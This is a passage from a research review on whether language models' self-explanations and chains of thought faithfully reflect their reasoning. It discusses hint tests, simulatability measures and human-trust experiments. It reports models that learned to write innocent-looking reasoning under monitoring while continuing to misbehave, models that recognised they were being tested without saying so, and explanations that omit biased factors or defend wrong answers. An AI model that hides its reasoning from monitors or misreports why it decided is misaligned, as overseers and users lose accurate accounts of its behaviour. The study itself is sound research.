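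The evidence on those rewards is mixed. Arcuschin and colleagues flagged 3.25% of pairs for Llama 3.1 70B, which hasn't had that later training, and 2.09% for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which has. The two models differ in other ways, but the result suggests that unfaithful explanations don't begin with the rewards. But rewards can make the problem worse. According to Barez and colleagues, Baker and colleagues found that when developers penalised models for suspicious chains of thought, the models learned to write innocent-looking ones while continuing to misbehave. R1's higher disclosure rate suggests that training can also help.

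The third possible cause is that models have little access to their own computation. Herrewijnen and colleagues claimed that they have none. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, give a more detailed picture. They looked for internal states that make a model readier to produce a particular word, either immediately or later on. Their method first measures how a small change at one layer of the model affects its final layer:

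*J* = average of ∂(final state) / ∂(state at this layer)

word scores = softmax(*W* × norm(*J* × *h*))

*h* is the model's state at a given layer. *W* turns a final state into a score for every word in the vocabulary, norm adjusts the scale, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The average covers a thousand prompts, so the method picks out what the model is generally ready to put into words, not just what it is about to write in one context.

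Gurnee and colleagues conclude that models have a small set of states they can report and reason with, and a much larger amount of processing they can't. When the researchers suppressed the reportable states, the model still wrote fluently and made simple inferences but struggled with more complex reasoning. Limited access therefore seems to be part of the problem, though models do have some access to their own processing. If Claude's two paths for addition belong to the unreportable part, it could only have answered by describing the textbook method.

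But a model can also leave out something it could have reported. In safety tests of Anthropic's models, the method sometimes found words such as "fake" and "fictional", apparently because the model had recognised that it was being tested, even when its output didn't mention this. The method is approximate and mostly finds ideas that can be expressed in a single word or word fragment, so it may miss a lot.

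Limited access is a poor explanation for why models don't mention hints, because the hint is in the prompt, where the model can read it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) applied a simpler version of the same kind of method to smaller models, using a hint that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. In chains of thought that never mentioned the professor, words related to the hint still ranked among the top five candidates at some points inside the model, often just before it stated its answer or changed direction with a word like "however". This makes simple lack of access less likely, though it doesn't prove that the model could have reported the hint's influence.

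These causes do not all fit a single account in which the model settles on an answer and then writes a justification. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested whether models settle on answers early by cutting chains of thought off after each sentence and asking for an answer. If the answer has stopped changing, the model had probably settled on it before writing the remaining sentences. They point out that such reasoning can still be faithful, just as someone who decides quickly may give the true reason afterwards. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that early answers and unfaithful reasoning tended to occur under different conditions. Models with strong prior beliefs about a question mostly gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought, but unfaithful reasoning was more likely when their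 beliefs were weak.

### Do hint tests exaggerate the problem?

Zaman and Srivastava argue that hint tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful, because leaving out a hint doesn't make the rest of an explanation false. They first repeated the usual test on three small models with three kinds of hint: the professor's opinion, an answer hidden in the prompt's formatting code, and black squares marking an option. In every setting, at least 80% of the explanations failed. They then examined the failures in other ways.

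They first replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots to see whether the answer changed, which would show that the chain had mattered. The answer changed for more than 20% of the failed explanations in many settings, and for 60% in one. In a second test, they made the model unlearn individual reasoning steps and checked whether its answer changed without a chain of thought. For one model, at least half of the explanations they could test contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned.

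These results show that the written reasoning often contributes to the answer, but it may still mislead the reader. In the cosine problem, the value of 0.8 may well have helped the model arrive at 4, but the model invented that value to fit the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava also collected 128 responses to each question and asked how likely it was that at least one of *k* explanations would mention the hint. If *n* responses switched to the hinted answer and *c* of them mentioned the hint, the probability is:

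faithful@*k* = 1 − (ways to choose *k* of the *n* − *c* silent responses) / (ways to choose *k* of all *n*)

With the professor hint, the share of cases where at least one of 16 explanations mentioned the hint came close to 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. The researchers read the increase with more explanations as a sign that the models were leaving the hint out for lack of space. However, this share can never fall as explanations are added, whatever the reason for the omissions. A model that mentioned the hint at random in 13% of its explanations would also reach about 90% with 16 explanations.

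They reply that if disclosure were random, more tries should increase it similarly for all three hints, but more tries made almost no difference for the hidden code and the black squares. Random disclosure would produce the same pattern, though, if the model mentioned the hints at different rates to begin with. If a model mentions a hint once in a thousand explanations, the chance of seeing it at least once in 16 tries is only 1.6%. A loan applicant would also normally receive only one explanation.

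Their best evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. It can act directly, or it can change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. To measure the second route, they took the reasoning that the model had written with the hint and attached it to the question without the hint:

indirect effect = P(hinted answer, given no hint and the reasoning written with it) − P(hinted answer, given no hint and the original reasoning)

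With the professor hint, this was reliably above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though none of the reasoning mentioned the professor. The reasoning therefore carried some of the hint's influence, rather than only justifying an answer already chosen.

That rules out the simplest criticism of chains of thought, but it might not reassure a reader, who sees the arguments that helped produce the answer but not the hint that shaped them. If the branch manager's remark led the model to focus on an applicant's debts, the debts did contribute to the refusal. But the applicant would still want to know that the same model approved her application when it had the same information about her debts but not the remark.

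This is also why selectivity can't fully justify leaving out the hint. A selective explanation may omit minor causes, but the hint test counts only cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. Apart from chance variation, it would not have switched without the hint. An explanation that treats the hint as irrelevant therefore fails the elimination test that Sullivan considers.

Zaman and Srivastava used another language model to decide whether each explanation mentioned the hint. It agreed with their own judgement 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were correct, and it found only 31% of the real mentions. Their conclusions about the other tests held when they looked only at explanations that contained none of the hint's words. Results varied with larger models. For Qwen-3-32B, which reasons before answering, extra tries produced more mentions of all three hints.

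Barez and colleagues accept that an incomplete chain of thought can help to catch a misbehaving model, because a monitor needs only some sign of bad intentions, not a full account of the computation. They also accept that models may depend more on their written reasoning when a task is too hard to do without it. But they argue that anyone who presents a chain of thought as an explanation should test it first and report the result.

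Developers who used hint tests might be tempted to train models to pass them. Zaman and Srivastava warn that a model could learn to mention planted hints without mentioning other influences more often. They note that Turpin and colleagues (2025) have trained models to report when they exploit flaws in how they are rewarded, but the tests closely resembled the training examples, so it is unclear whether such a model would also report an influence that nobody had planted.

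## How much do self-explanations help predict what a model will do?

An explanation that leaves out part of the cause can still be useful if it shows how the model will behave in other cases. Researchers test this by giving a predictor, either a person or an AI model, the model's answer to one question and its explanation, then asking how the model will answer a related question. They call the accuracy of these predictions *simulatability*. Self-explanations look better on this test than on hint tests, but the best results come from experiments in which AI models made the predictions, and people seem to gain much less from the explanations.

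### Plausible explanations and accurate predictions

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca. It answered yes and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader of that explanation would expect it to answer yes for pork belly too, but when asked, it answered no.

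To find out how often this happens, the researchers had language models write ten related yes/no questions for each explanation. Human annotators then judged which answer, if any, the explanation implied. They could use common sense to fill gaps. For example, "omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that pigs can, but implies nothing about whether pigs can swim. The main measure was:

precision = (questions where the model gives the answer its explanation implies) / (questions where the explanation implies an answer)

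GPT-4's precision was 81% when it reasoned before answering and 84% when it explained its answer afterwards. GPT-3.5 scored about 77% either way. As a check, Chen and colleagues made models explain the answer they had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%.

A second measure, generality, is 1 minus the average similarity between the questions an explanation covers. For example, "Humans do not consume meat" covers more varied questions than "Muslims do not consume pork". More general explanations were no more precise.

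Precision was also nearly uncorrelated with people's plausibility ratings (0.012), although the raters agreed with each other moderately well (0.39). This fits Hase and Bansal's finding that ratings don't predict how much an explanation helps. However, only about six of the ten questions per explanation were usable, so the precision estimates were rough and could hide a modest correlation.

A precision of 80% is also hard to interpret without a comparison, because someone who saw only the model's first answer, with no explanation, might have predicted many of its other answers correctly.

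### What an explanation adds

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* includes this comparison. A predictor sees a case, the model's answer and a similar case, and guesses the model's answer to the second one. It then guesses again with the explanation. The paper calls its measure *normalized simulatability gain* (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor's accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, NSG is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, so the explanation gave 30% of the possible improvement. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no benefit, and a negative score means the explanation made predictions less accurate.

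In January 2026, the researchers tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The models judged cases from seven datasets, deciding, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to leave. The test used 7,000 pairs of similar cases. In six of the datasets, the paired cases differed in at most two features. The seventh dataset consisted of traffic dilemmas. Five other models or members of the same families acted as predictors.

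Explanations helped for all 18 models. NSG ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B, and accuracy rose by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. These are some of the results:

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | Cases where all five predictors were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
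| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

The averages hide large differences between subjects. NSG was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the traffic dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%.

A short explanation can be more useful than a long one. For the Qwen models, the explanations written for users averaged 135 words and led to better predictions than the chains of thought, which averaged 722. The researchers suggest that only the explanations were required to name the important factors, and that predictors may struggle to find those factors in a long text.

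Some of the gain came from correcting the predictors' bias toward expecting the model's answer to change. When the answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change 17–39% of the time without an explanation and 12–20% with one. The explanation may have shown them which features mattered, or just made the first answer seem more settled. The two most accurate predictors had less of this bias and gained only about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others. Their NSG was about 23%, compared with 33–36% for the weaker predictors, so explanations may add less as predictors improve.

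### Explanations that mislead every predictor

For about 5–15% of the explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong even after reading the explanation. One such explanation was about a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. If the car continued, it would hit a barrier and kill the four men in the car: two doctors, an executive and one other. If it swerved, it would kill four women with the same occupations, who were crossing on a red signal.

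GPT-5.2 chose to continue. It explained that staying on course is generally better than swerving, and that a car shouldn't deliberately hit pedestrians when it has an alternative. The researchers then swapped the genders, so continuing would kill the women. Both principles still favoured continuing, but GPT-5.2 swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices after citing a principle against "taking active measures to cause direct harm". In both versions, the models chose the option that killed the men, but neither gave gender as a reason in its explanation.

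Each model answered each version only once, so a single reversal could be chance, but randomness doesn't explain most of the errors. The researchers asked two models the questions repeatedly to find their most likely answers. A predictor that knew those answers would have reached an NSG of 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35% using the models' explanations.

The 5–15% figure only approximates the rate at which explanations cause mistakes, because it includes cases where the predictors would have been wrong anyway and excludes explanations that misled four out of five predictors.

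Other explanations were misleading because they left out relevant information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married woman who worked as a manager earned more than $50,000, and it gave her job as the main reason. It predicted the opposite for a Black, divorced woman with the same job and education. The first explanation mentioned the gender pay gap but not race or marital status. Because race and marital status both changed, the example doesn't show which one mattered.

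The wider results give little support to the idea that such cases show models hiding social biases. In the income dataset, changing someone's education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, but changing their race, sex or age didn't. For breast cancer, changing whether the patient had received radiation therapy made a misleading explanation 1.83 times as likely. The researchers think models mostly have trouble describing their use of relevant features.

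### Do models know something about themselves?

A sensible explanation might help a predictor even if its writer knew nothing about the model. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. In all five families, the model's own explanations helped more than the replacements, with an NSG 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher.

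In one example, an employee had a low salary and had been at her company for up to two years. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that she would leave soon. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized her short time at the company, while Sonnet's emphasized her low pay and entry-level job for someone of her age and education. In the second case, she had three to five years at the company and a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly guessed each model's second answer when they saw that model's own explanation, but guessed wrong when they saw the other model's.

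The difference was usually much smaller. For the GPT-5 family, NSG was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with other models' explanations. Across the five families, other models' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit of the models' own, so most of the predictive value doesn't require special access to the model's computation. Models trained on similar text probably give many features similar weight, so one model's reasons can roughly describe another's decisions.

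*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* attributes the remaining advantage to *privileged self-knowledge*, information a model has about itself that an outside observer lacks. Some of the advantage could come from the model's written reasoning, but the Gemma models, which don't reason at length before answering, also had an advantage. This counts against the claim by Herrewijnen and colleagues that language models have no access to their own processes.

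This evidence isn't conclusive, though, because a model might just be consistent. If it writes about short tenure in one case, it will probably do so in the next, and an explanation written before the answer can influence that answer. The explanation would then help people predict what the model will do without any introspection by the model, just as a sample of someone's writing helps people predict what they will write next.

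### Predicting an output without naming its cause

The researchers assume that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. An explanation that helps with prediction isn't necessarily faithful, though, because it can still omit the main cause.

The loan applicant scored −6, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 0. Changing one or two of her four factors to the average gives ten possible applications, and the lender would approve five of them. A reader who knows only that she was refused might predict ten refusals and be right about five. The lender's explanation, which cites her debt and a missed payment, suggests that she would get the loan if she fixed both. Another explanation might cite only her postcode, which suggests that she would get the loan if her postcode were average.

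| Applications used in the test | Correct without an explanation | Correct with "debt and missed payment" | Correct with "postcode" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 5 | 6 (NSG 0.2) | 9 (NSG 0.8) |
| Only the six that keep her postcode | 5 | 6 (NSG 1) | 5 (NSG 0) |

Over all ten applications, the story gets a positive score even though it omits her largest loss. The postcode explanation scores much higher, as it should. But if the test includes only people from her area, the story gets a perfect score and the postcode explanation gets zero, although the lender's model is the same.

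A real test has the same limitation. If a feature rarely varies between the paired cases, an explanation loses little by omitting it. For Qwen 3 32B, NSG fell as the researchers allowed the two cases to differ in more features, so the model's explanations were a better guide to very similar cases than to more distant ones. The researchers also warn that NSG is an average, so it may not give enough assurance where a single failure could be serious.

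### People gain less than models

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) included people as well as models. It used general-knowledge questions from the same collection as Chen and colleagues, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Twenty-eight volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-ups on 50 questions it had already answered, first without its explanations and then with them.

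Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, an NSG of about 5%. That is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance. But their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Seeing the questions a second time may have contributed to this increase, but the explanations didn't improve accuracy to the same extent.

Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question. One volunteer read that a national programme provides school lunches to eligible students and used this to predict what GPT-4 would say about who is guaranteed lunch. Sometimes, though, a convincing detail led people to abandon a correct prediction. One volunteer wrote that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous because the explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs.

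When language models did the predicting, explanations raised accuracy by about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. These gains may be inflated, because the models first decided whether they could infer an answer, and an explanation could make them more willing to guess. On the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, with or without explanations.

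Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. But those annotators had passed a qualifying test and were judging what an explanation logically implied. Hong and Roth's volunteers did a task closer to what ordinary users do, so a gain measured by having models make the predictions may be a poor guide to how much users will learn. However, the volunteers saw explanations only from GPT-4, and newer models might give more useful ones.

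### Why measures of faithfulness disagree

Researchers disagree on whether larger models give more faithful explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* compares its results with those of three other studies. Siegel and colleagues (2025) insert a word into the input and check whether the explanation mentions the word when it affects the answer. Matton and colleagues (2025) use a language model to identify the concepts in a question, then change one concept at a time. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) compare the parts of the input that influenced the answer with those that influenced the explanation.

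| Study | What a faithful explanation should do | Result for larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Siegel and colleagues | Mention an added word that matters | More faithful |
| Matton and colleagues | Reflect which concepts matter | Less faithful |
| Parcalabescu and Frank | Depend on the same inputs as the answer | Mixed |
| *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* | Help predict answers to similar cases | Better at first, then no clear trend |

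These measures test different things. A long explanation has more chances to mention an inserted word but may be harder to use for prediction. An explanation can also depend on the same inputs as the answer and still misdescribe how those inputs affected the answer.

The range of models tested also matters. Within the Qwen 3 family, NSG rose steadily from 11.0% for the smallest model to 35.6% for the largest. But GPT-5.2 scored only 2 points higher than the much smaller GPT-5 nano, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored lower than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5. A study with many very small models is therefore more likely to find that size helps. The subject makes a difference too, since Matton and colleagues also found explanations less faithful on ethical questions.

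Artificial changes to the input can distort the results. The NSG paper reports that Matton and colleagues' method, applied to the breast cancer data, produced a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. A model's answer about an impossible patient may reveal little about how it treats real patients.

In July 2026, Herrewijnen and colleagues objected more broadly to tests that change the input and compare the outputs. They point out that a model's answers can vary randomly, or change because of something a person would consider irrelevant, such as a missing comma. A model may also ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training. Some models still label a text as positive or negative after researchers have removed every word that expresses a feeling. Artificial inputs may also contain patterns that help a model pass the test.

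NSG avoids some of these problems. Most of its cases come from existing datasets, and one model's score stayed between 26% and 30% across three versions of the prompt. But the main experiment used only one answer per case, and stored knowledge may have affected some results. Gemini 3 Pro showed signs of recognising the diabetes dataset in four explanations.

The objection about stored knowledge is weaker than the others. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that if a model says certain words decided its answer but gives the same answer without them, that is evidence against the explanation.

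Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, changed only the wording of a tool. Four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, had to submit data to a system that always rejected it, and rated their own distress from 1 to 7 at each step. One tool was described as resetting their "internal processing state" and relieving strain, but it had no effect on the task. After the models used it, their ratings fell by 1.17 points on average. A tool that only reported the system's status had a smaller effect.

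Models may have chosen the reset tool when their ratings were unusually high, in which case some of the fall would have happened anyway. Szeider also allows that reading the description might have changed something inside the models, which they then reported correctly. Either way, the ratings were a poor guide to progress on the task. The ratings also describe a state rather than explain a decision, so the experiment doesn't show that explanations of decisions are equally easy to influence.

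Explanations can fail in many ways, so one score can't establish that they are faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* likewise argues that no single measure or form of explanation is enough for every task.

### Training models to explain themselves

Chen and colleagues suggested, but did not try, rewarding a model when its explanations let another language model predict its answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* suggests using NSG as a reward in the same way, but doesn't test the idea either.

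Other researchers have trained models to report on themselves. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) concluded that language models can describe complex internal processes behind their decisions, and that training improves these descriptions. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained models to report hidden objectives, and Joglekar and colleagues (2025) used confessions to train them to be honest. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* cites these studies as evidence that training can make models' reports of internal information more accurate, but says only that this may carry over to explanations of ordinary decisions.

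Ordinary training may already make self-explanations more useful for prediction. The developers of Olmo 3 released copies of the model from successive stages of its training, so the researchers could calculate NSG at each stage. NSG stayed flat or fell while the model learned from large amounts of text. It then mostly rose as the developers trained the model to act as an assistant, reaching 34.3% in the final reasoning version, though one stage of training on instructions lowered it. None of this training aimed at faithful explanations, and some of the rise may come from the model learning to write clearly and answer in the requested format. This evidence also comes from only one family of models.

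*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses highlighted parts of the input to guide the written explanation. The explanation then doesn't rely only on the model's own account, but it could repeat any errors in the highlights.

A model rewarded for NSG might learn to make decisions that fit its explanations, which would make the explanations more reliable but could make the decisions worse. Or it might learn to use phrases that help the predictor models but mean nothing to people, much as the film-review classifiers encoded a verdict in the position of the highlighted words. Since explanations helped Hong and Roth's volunteers far less than they helped language models, developers who train on NSG would still need to test the explanations on people.

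## Can an unfaithful explanation change what people believe and decide?

People can rate an explanation highly and then ignore it, so ratings alone don't show whether unfaithful explanations cause harm. Researchers have therefore also tested whether explanations change what people believe, which answers they accept and which models they would approve. These experiments examine two harms that are easy to confuse.

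Suppose a loan officer reviews decisions made by a lender's AI model. The model rejects a man who would have repaid his loan, and its explanation persuades the officer to agree. It also rejects a woman who would have defaulted, but mainly because of her postcode. The explanation mentions only her debt and a missed payment, so the officer accepts a decision she would have objected to if she had known the reason. Checking the applicants' finances more closely could reveal the mistake about the man, but would only make the officer more confident about rejecting the woman.

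A faithful explanation can also make people accept a wrong answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a model can be wrong and still give a faithful account of how it went wrong. An experiment that compares right answers with wrong ones therefore varies correctness and may reveal nothing about faithfulness. To vary faithfulness, researchers have to keep the model's answers the same and change whether the explanation gives the model's real reasons.

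### Leaving out race and gender

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) did this with a model that predicted whether defendants released on bail would flee or commit another crime. They first asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant such a model should use or leave out. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider whether the defendant had been in jail before and whether they had failed to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students most wanted included. Its predictions were right about 83% of the time.

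In the main experiment, 41 of the students saw either the model's own rules or one of three explanations of it. They then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

| What the students saw | Names race and gender | Names past jail and missed court dates | Agreement with the model | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
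| Explanation with all four factors | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of the four | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the approved factors | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

All three explanations matched the model's outputs almost perfectly, so high fidelity did not keep the students from being misled. Most of them approved the model when the explanation left out race and gender, and almost none did when it included them. The reasons the students gave for their decisions fit this pattern. Naming past jail time and missed court dates made no difference when race and gender were also listed. It may have raised approval when they weren't, but the rise from 70% to 88% amounts to only one or two people.

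With about ten students in each group, these percentages are very rough, but the gap between one in ten and seven in ten is too large to put down to chance. The students may have been unusually alert to race and gender, because the researchers had first asked them which facts a model shouldn't use. Lakkaraju and Bastani also designed the explanations to mislead, so the experiment shows what a dishonest developer could achieve, not how often ordinary methods have this effect. They warned every student that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, and most students still approved the model. The experiment had no unwarned group, so we can't tell whether the warning made them a little more careful.

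The students approved a model that relied on facts they had said it shouldn't use, including in the cases it got right. The model made the same predictions whichever explanation they read, so they weren't accepting worse answers. The lender's explanation could likewise lead people who object to scoring by postcode to approve a model that does it.

### Arguments for any answer

Lakkaraju and Bastani's explanations were lists of rules, but a language model can write a fluent argument for almost any answer, including a wrong one. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2026) tested how far such arguments change people's judgement about common sense, where everyone has some expertise. They took 100 questions from two collections, one about social situations and one about general knowledge of everyday life. They paired each question with the answer its collection counts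 as right and with one wrong answer, which gave 200 question-answer pairs.

One question was where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the right answer was "bedroom". GPT-4o argued for this answer by saying that a bedroom is quiet and private, and against it by saying that many people share their bedrooms. Neither argument adds evidence about the person in the question.

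People rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) through 3 (plausible) to 5 (very likely). Palta and colleagues collected 3,000 of these ratings, some of them from people who saw both arguments at once, and took the ratings without arguments from an earlier study. These were the averages for people who saw one argument or none:

| Questions | Answer | No argument | Argument for | Argument against |
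|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social situations | Right | 4.11 | 3.84 | 2.72 |
| Social situations | Wrong | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 |
| Everyday knowledge | Right | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 |
| Everyday knowledge | Wrong | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 |

Supporting arguments raised the ratings of wrong answers by almost half a point, and opposing arguments lowered the ratings of right answers by more than a point. On the social questions, wrong answers with a supporting argument scored slightly higher than right answers with an opposing one.

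Oddly, people rated right answers lower when they came with a supporting argument. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious answer is "plausible", readers infer that it is no more than plausible. Or the people in the earlier study may have used the scale differently. Comparing arguments for and against an answer avoids this problem, because both sets of ratings come from the new study. In that comparison, the direction of the argument moved the average rating by 0.6 to 1.1 points.

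The researchers also collected 13,600 ratings from 17 language models. Arguments for wrong answers shifted the models' ratings about twice as much as people's. Arguments for right answers raised the models' ratings, whereas they lowered people's. Researchers who substitute language models for human readers could therefore overestimate how persuasive an explanation is, or get the direction of its effect wrong.

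GPT-4o wrote these arguments for both sides on request, so they don't explain any model's decision and are neither faithful nor unfaithful. The experiment shows that generated text can change beliefs even when it contains no new evidence. This matters for explanations because a language model that has made a mistake can defend it just as fluently. Herrewijnen and colleagues report that Ajwani and colleagues (2025) use the term *adversarial helpfulness* for explanations that make a wrong answer look right.

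### Accepting wrong answers

To see whether people notice such mistakes, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, showed 205 people answers to 40 test questions on subjects such as medicine, business and law. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong, and a language model had written an explanation supporting each one. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they had based the rating on.

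Participants said they had relied on the explanation about 65% of the time. In those cases, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones. Fan and colleagues conclude that people can't detect a wrong answer when the explanation is persuasive.

This comparison makes people look more gullible than they were. People who recognise a wrong answer will probably say they relied on their own knowledge, which excludes them from the comparison. When people said this, their average trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Across all the questions, trust was almost 0.4 points lower for wrong answers than for right ones, so people noticed some of the mistakes but far from all. The study also had no group that saw answers without explanations, so it can't show that the explanations made wrong answers more believable.

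Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, did include people who saw only the answer. Their participants had finished high school and judged answers to problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, which the researchers chose because few of the participants could solve them. Each person saw eight answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. Groups of 25 saw different kinds of explanation, or none. These are some of the results:

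| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |

Palod and colleagues found that an argument for the model's answer, written afterwards, raised people's acceptance of right answers by about 14 percentage points and of wrong ones by about 4. The model's full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about as much and left acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged. The researchers conclude that both persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right, but these results support a weaker claim.

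Their own measure of misplaced trust supports the milder reading:

false trust = (wrong answers that people accepted) / (all answers that people accepted)

This was 47.3% for people who saw only the answer, and between 41.9% and 43.9% for the three kinds of explanation in the table. Palod and colleagues attribute the high figure for bare answers to people's limited knowledge of the subjects. But the other groups had the same limits, and the explanations seem to have helped them a little. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so none of the differences between kinds of explanation is reliable.

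Two other studies, both cited by Palod and colleagues, found clearer harm. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that language models' explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers to general-knowledge questions. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people agree more with an AI system regardless of whether it was right.

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people relied less on wrong answers when they came with sources. Fan and colleagues found that citations and statistics won trust most reliably, even for wrong answers. The results may differ because people can check a genuine source, whereas Fan and colleagues' language model wrote the citations as part of its argument. If so, developers should count a citation as a safeguard only when the reader can check it.

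### Real reasoning and a later argument

Palod and colleagues didn't measure faithfulness, but they did compare the reasoning DeepSeek-R1 wrote before it answered with arguments that a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote afterwards without any record of how R1 had worked. People found V3's arguments helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer 83% of the time, compared with 56.5% for R1's reasoning. R1's reasoning may itself have been unfaithful, as studies have often found chains of thought to be, but it at least came from the model that produced the answer.

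The reasoning was also useful when people disliked it. People accepted 87% of the answers when they found the reasoning helpful, but only 56% of their judgements were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% of the answers and were correct 67% of the time. Most of the answers that came with unhelpful reasoning were wrong, so confusion was a fairly good warning sign. A developer who replaces confused reasoning with a clear, well-written story may remove that warning without making the answer better.

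Studies that compare faithful with unfaithful explanations don't always find that the unfaithful ones do more harm. In the tweet experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues, faithful highlights seemed to lend a mistake more support than random ones did. Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that people considered language model answers with unfaithful explanations as trustworthy as answers with genuine ones when they saw the two kinds separately. The study measured what people reported, and they might have acted differently.

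### Explanations that fail to persuade

The Eurovision study by Spillner and colleagues recorded people's decisions. Eighty participants listened to clips of ten old songs, read the lyrics and guessed whether each song had finished first or last. They then saw predictions presented as an AI's and could change their guesses. The researchers had calculated these predictions without an AI, using each participant's own guesses, so that the predictions contradicted about half of the guesses and were right exactly half the time.

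Half the participants also read an explanation for each prediction. ChatGPT had written it around a randomly chosen line of the song, so it was unrelated to how the prediction was made. Seven of the 40 people who read these explanations adopted at least one of the AI's suggestions, compared with 10 of the 40 who saw only the predictions. A difference of three people could easily be chance, and people in both groups gave in to 8% of contrary suggestions on average. The result is best read as no effect, not as evidence that false explanations made people less likely to adopt the suggestions.

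The participants hadn't noticed that the explanations were false. Most of those who commented on them found them at least somewhat plausible. Some explanations praised the singer's delivery, and nobody remarked on this, although the researchers had told participants that the AI knew only the artist, the country and the lyrics. The few who filled in a trust questionnaire reported slightly more trust if they had read explanations. So people can believe a false explanation without acting on it.

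The design may have made participants harder to persuade, because they had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's. They also had good reason to keep their answers, since on their own they guessed correctly 63–70% of the time, more often than the AI did. The study had no group that received faithful explanations.

Honest explanations can also make no difference. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) tested whether people's trust in an AI system rose and fell with the reliability of its individual predictions. Showing the system's confidence in each prediction helped, but explaining the predictions had no noticeable effect. Spillner and colleagues presume this was because the explanations didn't reveal any flaws that people could recognise.

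### What protects people

People are better at resisting a wrong answer when they can check it. On easy questions, Fan and colleagues' participants gave wrong answers an average trust of 3.69 and right ones 4.98. On hard questions they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. The subject also mattered:

| Subject | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
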